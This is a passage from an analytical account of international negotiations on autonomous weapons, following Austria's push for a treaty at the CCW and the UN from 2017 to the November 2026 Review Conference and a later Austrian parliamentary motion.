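France and Germany had proposed a middle course in 2017. Governments would declare that people should make the final decisions on the use of force and keep control over autonomous weapons. They could later add a code of conduct, confidence-building measures and a body to review new technology. Belgium, Finland, Ireland, Norway, Poland, Spain, Sri Lanka, Sweden and Switzerland seemed to favour this approach in August 2018. Acheson first counted Australia among them, but days later named it as one of the five countries that blocked anything beyond discussion.

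Supporters thought a declaration could record what governments already agreed on while they worked on the rest, and some saw it as a step towards a treaty. Acheson objected that a declaration was no easier to get than a treaty in a consensus forum, since the United States and Russia would reject any text they disliked. Both countries refused a declaration and a treaty in August. A declaration might still have attracted governments unwilling to accept legal duties, but only if its supporters had taken it outside the CCW, which supporters of a treaty could also do.

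### Whether existing law was enough

Both sides agreed that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The opponents concluded that governments should apply it faithfully and review new weapons before using them. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to conduct such reviews. The United States has not ratified the protocol but has its own review process.

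Austria and its partners replied that general rules are not enough without specific ones. The CCW itself is based on this idea. When governments restricted mines, the law already prohibited indiscriminate attacks, but each army judged for itself whether its weapons complied. Reviews of autonomous weapons have the same weakness. Knut Dörmann, the ICRC's chief legal officer, told the group in August 2018 that much of the process is left to states' discretion. Governments publish few of their reviews, so outsiders can hardly judge their quality. It was also unclear whether a weapon that learns would need a new review each time it changed. Russia nevertheless opposed any universal, mandatory mechanism for reviews.

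The Netherlands raised a different problem in March 2019, warning that hurried agreements could "weaken or hollow out existing humanitarian protections". A treaty that lists forbidden weapons can make unlisted ones look permitted. Negotiators can guard against this by stating that older law still applies, as the CCW's preamble does with the Martens clause.

Brazil argued that a treaty would not harm states that already obeyed the law. This is a good answer to Britain, because a treaty without practical effect would burden a law-abiding government very little. It is a weaker answer to the United States, because a treaty could ban weapons that are lawful today, and a country that gave them up might face rivals that kept them.

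In August 2018, delegates heard about a weapon of this kind, an anti-tank artillery shell. A person chooses only the target area. The shell releases two munitions, each with heat and radar sensors that can scan an area 200 metres across. Each munition attacks if it detects a target and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can call it back. The shell had been in service for fifteen years and passed legal reviews in two countries. The presenter argued that autonomy made it precise enough to do less damage than an ordinary explosive warhead.

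### Fewer civilian deaths

The United States made its fullest case for such weapons in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), which urged governments not to "stigmatize or ban" the technology. The paper argued that software can find civilians in hours of surveillance video, predict the damage from a strike, guide munitions more accurately and make them harmless if they miss. As an example of the value of accuracy, it cited the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. It also argued that automatic defences against rockets can give soldiers time to consider their response instead of firing back at once.

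These are real benefits, but most do not require a machine to choose the target. People chose the bridge as a target, and a treaty on human control would not ban laser-guided bombs. The paper's strongest example is the CBU-105, a bomb whose submunitions use sensors to find and attack tanks and other armoured vehicles. Like the artillery shell, it might or might not be legal under the treaty Austria wanted.

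Austria (2019) replied to such claims in March of that year, in a statement that names no speaker. It said that any military value had to be weighed against the risks. It warned that accurate data is scarce in war, so a system trained on what is available may be biased, and that a system that keeps learning can multiply its errors. People may also be unable to explain why a system chose a target. Austria therefore insisted that they be able to retrace and understand a weapon's choices, and that its operator understand its target profiles, the descriptions it compares with what its sensors detect. Austria said it could not accept self-learning systems that change their own target profiles, or a system that "might choose to attack humans".

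This was more precise than anything in the 2018 proposal. It gave negotiators two possible prohibitions, and neither obviously covers a shell with fixed sensors that attacks tanks.

In its paper that month, Russia also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that results from an operator's errors, mental state, or "ethical, religious or moral stance". Hajnoczi had objected that a machine has no moral judgement or mercy, and Russia agreed but considered this an advantage.

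### What the consensus rule left unanswered

The complaint about definitions received a fair answer, which was that governments can define a weapon while negotiating about it. The United States itself thought the group could work without a definition. Austria partly answered the argument about claimed benefits, but nobody answered Russia's question about how much control is enough.

The opponents left more unanswered, because they could block a mandate without persuading anyone. In April 2015 the United States said it was "premature" to determine where the discussions should lead. In 2018 the five opponents still called concrete action premature, and they did not have to say what would make it timely. In March 2019 the "Austrian ambassador", whom Acheson does not name, warned that diplomacy "should not be overtaken by realities on the ground". The speaker may have been Hajnoczi or Tichy-Fisslberger,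 his successor in Geneva.

Because the rule prevented negotiations, the treaty's supporters also did not have to agree on a draft that settled whether the anti-tank shell was legal.

### Eleven principles

In August 2019 the group added an eleventh guiding principle, that the interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law (Digital Watch, *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting*, 2019). The parties adopted the group's recommendations that November, according to SIPRI.

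The principles reflected part of Austria's case on accountability, since they affirm that people must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons. But they do not require meaningful human control over critical functions, and a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody can control after launch. Moyes (2019) was especially critical of the first principle, that humanitarian law continues to apply fully to all weapons. He thought it added nothing and only narrowed the discussion by leaving out human rights law.

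The compromise over "benefits" also helped the treaty's opponents. In September 2020 the United States cited the principle about upholding humanitarian law as recognition that the technology can help armies comply. Its *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) described achieving humanitarian and security benefits as one of the main challenges the weapons posed. When Hajnoczi retired in October 2020, the group's mandate was still only to "explore and agree on possible recommendations", according to SIPRI.

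## Austria's campaign after Hajnoczi, 2021 to 2026

Alexander Kmentt returned in 2021 to the disarmament department that Hajnoczi had headed, and ran it until he moved to Geneva in 2025. He had organised the 2014 Vienna conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, and under him Austria used similar methods against autonomous weapons. It held conferences, got sympathetic governments to support a joint statement, and then took the issue to the General Assembly.

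On 24 February 2021, four months after Hajnoczi retired, the Austrian parliament passed a resolution asking the government to pursue an international ban on autonomous weapons. That September the foreign ministry held an online conference on how to safeguard human control over the weapons.

The CCW held its own Review Conference in December, with little to work from. According to SIPRI, some delegations, particularly India and Cuba, resisted most of the expert group's draft report, and the Belgian chair had to issue it as a summary on his own responsibility. Cuba, which had called for a ban as early as 2014, used the consensus rule to stop a text, as the military powers also did.

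### Two tiers

The 2018 proposal called for meaningful human control over critical functions but named no weapon that a treaty would forbid. Austria and its allies later recast that demand as the two-tier approach. A working paper by Argentina and 22 other states, including Austria (2022), still said in general terms that people must make decisions on the use of force. Austria's 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General was much more specific.

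Austria would prohibit any autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control. It would also prohibit weapons that select and attack people in a way that violates human dignity, the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. All other autonomous weapons would stay legal, under rules that ensure meaningful human control.

Austria justifies the two prohibitions differently. It says that unpredictable weapons would violate international humanitarian law anyway, so a treaty would mostly spell out a duty that armies already have. It does not say this of weapons that target people, which it calls "unacceptable". The case for banning those weapons depends on the moral objection, as Greece had suggested in 2015 it would have to.

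Austria sets conditions for human control of the weapons it would allow. Users must understand how a weapon works and assess the setting in which they will use it. They may then have to limit its operating time, the area it covers, the number of attacks and the types of target. An operator must be able to judge the weapon's foreseeable effects on legal and moral grounds. If machine learning or new data changes how the weapon works, someone must check again that these conditions are met. Austria also wants safeguards against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's recommendations too readily.

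The anti-tank shell that delegates heard about in 2018 would probably be legal under this scheme, because it searches only a small area and attacks vehicles. A drone that picks out fighters in a town would probably be illegal, but governments could disagree about whether "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person" covers every autonomous weapon aimed at people or only some of them. The ICRC avoids this problem by recommending a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people.

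The conditions partly address Russia's complaint that nobody could develop criteria for human control. They identify what a commander must limit, but set no maximum number of minutes or square kilometres. Fixed numbers might not work in a treaty, since an hour over open sea is very different from an hour over a city. But without them, each army would still decide for itself how much control is enough.

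Austria also widened the scope of the treaty it wanted. It dropped the word "lethal" because humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death. It also insisted on including human rights law and international criminal law, since police forces and others may use such weapons outside war. The United States and Russia had resisted a reference to human rights law in 2018.

### The votes in New York

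In October 2022 Austria read a joint statement to the First Committee on behalf of 70 states, warning of the risks of autonomous weapons and calling for internationally agreed rules. The statement was not binding, but it had enough support that Austria could expect to win a vote. A year later Austria put forward the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject.

The Assembly has taken up the subject every year since. The First Committee votes on each draft before the full Assembly does, and the two totals differ slightly. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported the latest committee vote, held on 29 October 2026. Løvold works for Lex International, an organisation that supports a treaty.

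| Text | For–against–abstaining | Against | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241 (2023) | 152–4–11, full Assembly | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | Asked the Secretary-General to gather governments' views and report on them |
| Resolution 79/62 (2024) | 166–3–15, full Assembly | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Convened consultations in New York, open to all UN members |
| Draft of 2025 | 156–5–8, First Committee | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations |
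| Draft of 2026 | 163–5–9, First Committee | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

The United States voted for the first two texts, which asked only for a report and for talks, but against the third, which looked ahead to negotiations. A new administration had taken office in the meantime, so the wording may not be the only reason for the change. Few other governments withdrew their support as the texts became more demanding. The UN General Assembly's draft *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists 21 initial sponsors, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Switzerland but none of the major military powers.

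States can vote for these resolutions without supporting a treaty. The 2026 text calls for "an instrument", which could be a political declaration. Estimates of how many states want binding rules range from about 100 to 130, well below the 163 that voted in favour.

The New York consultations on 12–13 May 2025 let the more than 60 UN members outside the CCW take part on equal terms, but the meeting had no power to draft anything. In the nuclear case, the Assembly had convened treaty negotiations itself. The drafts of 2025 and 2026 instead referred the matter back to Geneva, presumably because many supporters still wanted a treaty that the military powers might join.

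### Vienna, April 2024

On 29 and 30 April 2024, between the first two resolutions, Austria hosted a conference in Vienna called *Humanity at the Crossroads*. More than 1,000 people attended, including delegates from 144 states, more than belong to the CCW. Austria described it as the largest gathering on autonomous weapons so far. Costa Rica, Luxembourg, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, and Trinidad and Tobago had organised regional conferences on the subject.

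Foreign Minister Alexander Schallenberg told the conference that this was the "Oppenheimer moment" of our generation. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later argued for international control of nuclear energy. In its submission to the UN, Austria said only that this "could be" such a moment. The comparison works as a warning about timing, but it is not encouraging, because governments failed to agree on international control and an arms race followed. Autonomous weapons may be harder to contain than nuclear ones, because they need no rare material and much of what makes them autonomous is software.

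Austria set out the results in a chair's summary, which a host writes on its own responsibility. According to Austria, the summary covers human control, accountability, compliance with international law and human dignity. It has little legal weight because governments did not have to agree to each sentence. But no single government could veto it, and Austria could submit it to the Secretary-General for the report that resolution 78/241 had requested.

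The Austrian parliament had backed the campaign again two weeks before the conference, in an all-party motion of 17 April that urged the government to keep working for a binding treaty. Austria also endorsed the goal of concluding the treaty by 2026, which the Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had set in October 2023.

### The text of September 2026

In Geneva, the CCW's parties had agreed in 2023 on a new mandate for the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group could therefore draft possible contents for a treaty without first deciding whether the instrument would be one. From 2024 its Dutch chair presented and revised a "rolling text" of these elements.

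In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. That November, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a working paper on behalf of 44 states, including Austria, France and Germany. France and Germany had preferred a political declaration in 2018, so their support was a gain. According to Automated Decision Research, more than 70 states supported the text as a basis for negotiations by September 2026.

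On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that the CCW's 128 parties had agreed on a text. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a definition of the weapons and a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. Before the agreement, the United States and Russia had deleted or weakened provisions that most governments supported. Someone familiar with the talks told the Washington Post, "It was death by a thousand paper cuts" (quoted in Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026).

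### What governments wanted from the Review Conference

In October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the CCW to start negotiations on a new protocol. Under their proposal, the expert group would meet for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft by the end of that year. Like the 2018 proposal, it did not list specific prohibitions. But it set a deadline and gave negotiators the September elements to build on, whereas in 2018 they would have started with almost nothing.

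Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with the mandate, circulated a version with a slower timetable on 23 October. It provided for 15 days of negotiation a year in 2027 and 2028 and kept the aim of a draft protocol.

The European states were divided. On 22 October a group of 50 countries that included France, Germany and Italy, but not Britain, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by The Guardian. Yet by mid-November France and Germany had joined Britain in proposing to negotiate an instrument that might or might not be binding. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch described this proposal in The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). France and Germany may have wanted a fallback in case the stricter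 mandate failed, but the treaty's opponents could now see in advance that part of the majority would accept less.

The United States proposed a five-year mandate for talks on a non-binding agreement and still held that existing law was sufficient. Russia had resisted binding rules before but did not announce a position. A senior Western diplomat expected Russia to stop the European Union, which attends the CCW as an observer, from speaking.

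### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. Early in the week, a clear majority nevertheless backed a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. Most of the bargaining over the wording took place in private. Løvold (2026), who wanted a treaty, gives the fullest account of it in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written within hours of the defeat.

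By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Some delegations wanted to "consider and formulate" rather than "negotiate", and to replace "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon a new draft offered a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law, adding new rules "where appropriate". The old dispute over whether existing law was enough was now part of the mandate itself.

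The talks ran past their deadline that evening. Russia repeatedly objected and proposed small amendments, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian ambassador, pleaded with delegates for a compromise, saying they could not leave "with empty hands".

During the night the treaty's supporters gave up the word "protocol". They first accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that governments would presume to be a protocol, and then dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning the draft still required the group to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. The Russian head of delegation is said to have had no instructions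 from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. They left its legal force undecided.

### Progress or failure

According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), negotiators said the agreement was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament could still function. The new mandate gives this view some support, because it covers the instrument itself, while the 2023 mandate covered only the elements of one. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, described the task as drafting, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The United States had wanted five years of talks on a non-binding text, but it accepted two years of talks that left open whether the text would be binding. Løvold's judgement that Russia and the United States got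 what they had sought therefore seems too strong, at least for the United States.

The word "elaborate" may also matter less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2019 Russia sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which then produced a treaty. The more important difference is that the cybercrime mandate specified a convention, while the CCW's refers only to an instrument.

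One can argue that Austria's campaign has failed because the parties have not promised that the instrument will be binding, and any of them can block a binding one, either in the expert group or when the group reports back. The mandate also omits prohibitions and restrictions, the two halves of Austria's approach. Supporters can still propose them, but opponents can reply that nobody agreed to discuss them. Human Rights Watch called the result disappointing, and Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said delay puts civilians at risk while armies are already using the technology.

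Both readings are consistent with the text, but the forum's history better supports the pessimistic one. The CCW has not adopted a protocol since 2003, and the governments that weakened the mandate will have the same veto in 2028. The new deadline gives treaty supporters a date on which they can declare the forum exhausted, as they did with mines and cluster munitions, though Løvold thinks they should leave now.

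They could also propose a new protocol within the convention. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had pointed out in August that Article 8 lets any party do so by writing to the Secretary-General. If a majority (at least 65 parties) agrees, a negotiating conference must follow, and states outside the CCW may attend. Enough governments seem to favour a treaty to reach that number, but they cannot make Russia or the United States accept the outcome.

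### A ban at home

Nine days after the conference, the foreign affairs committee of Austria's National Council voted unanimously for a motion by the three governing parties (the conservative ÖVP, the Social Democrats and the liberal NEOS). APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026) reports that the motion calls on the foreign minister to keep working for a binding international ban on autonomous weapons without human control over their critical functions. In line with the two-tier approach, it also calls for international rules on all other autonomous weapons, as well as a common position among EU states.

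The Greens voted for the motion but also introduced their own, which added a demand for a national law against fully autonomous weapons that operate unpredictably and choose human targets by themselves. Gudrun Kugler of the ÖVP said the parties agreed on practically all the core demands, but that there were concerns about Austria acting alone.

David Stögmüller, a Green member, countered that Austria could not credibly represent its position without a national ban. He believed resistance to it came from a single section of the defence ministry. The far-right FPÖ said it could support both motions. Foreign Minister Beate Meinl-Reisinger called the subject a core theme of Austrian foreign policy and said AI in weapons raises the question of who is ultimately responsible for military operations.

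Austria has banned weapons ahead of international treaties before. Its law against anti-personnel mines took effect in January 1997, eight months before governments adopted the mine ban treaty in Oslo, and parliament outlawed cluster munitions in December 2007, five months before the Dublin conference adopted a treaty banning them. A national ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to write because parliament would first have to define them and decide how much human control is enough.
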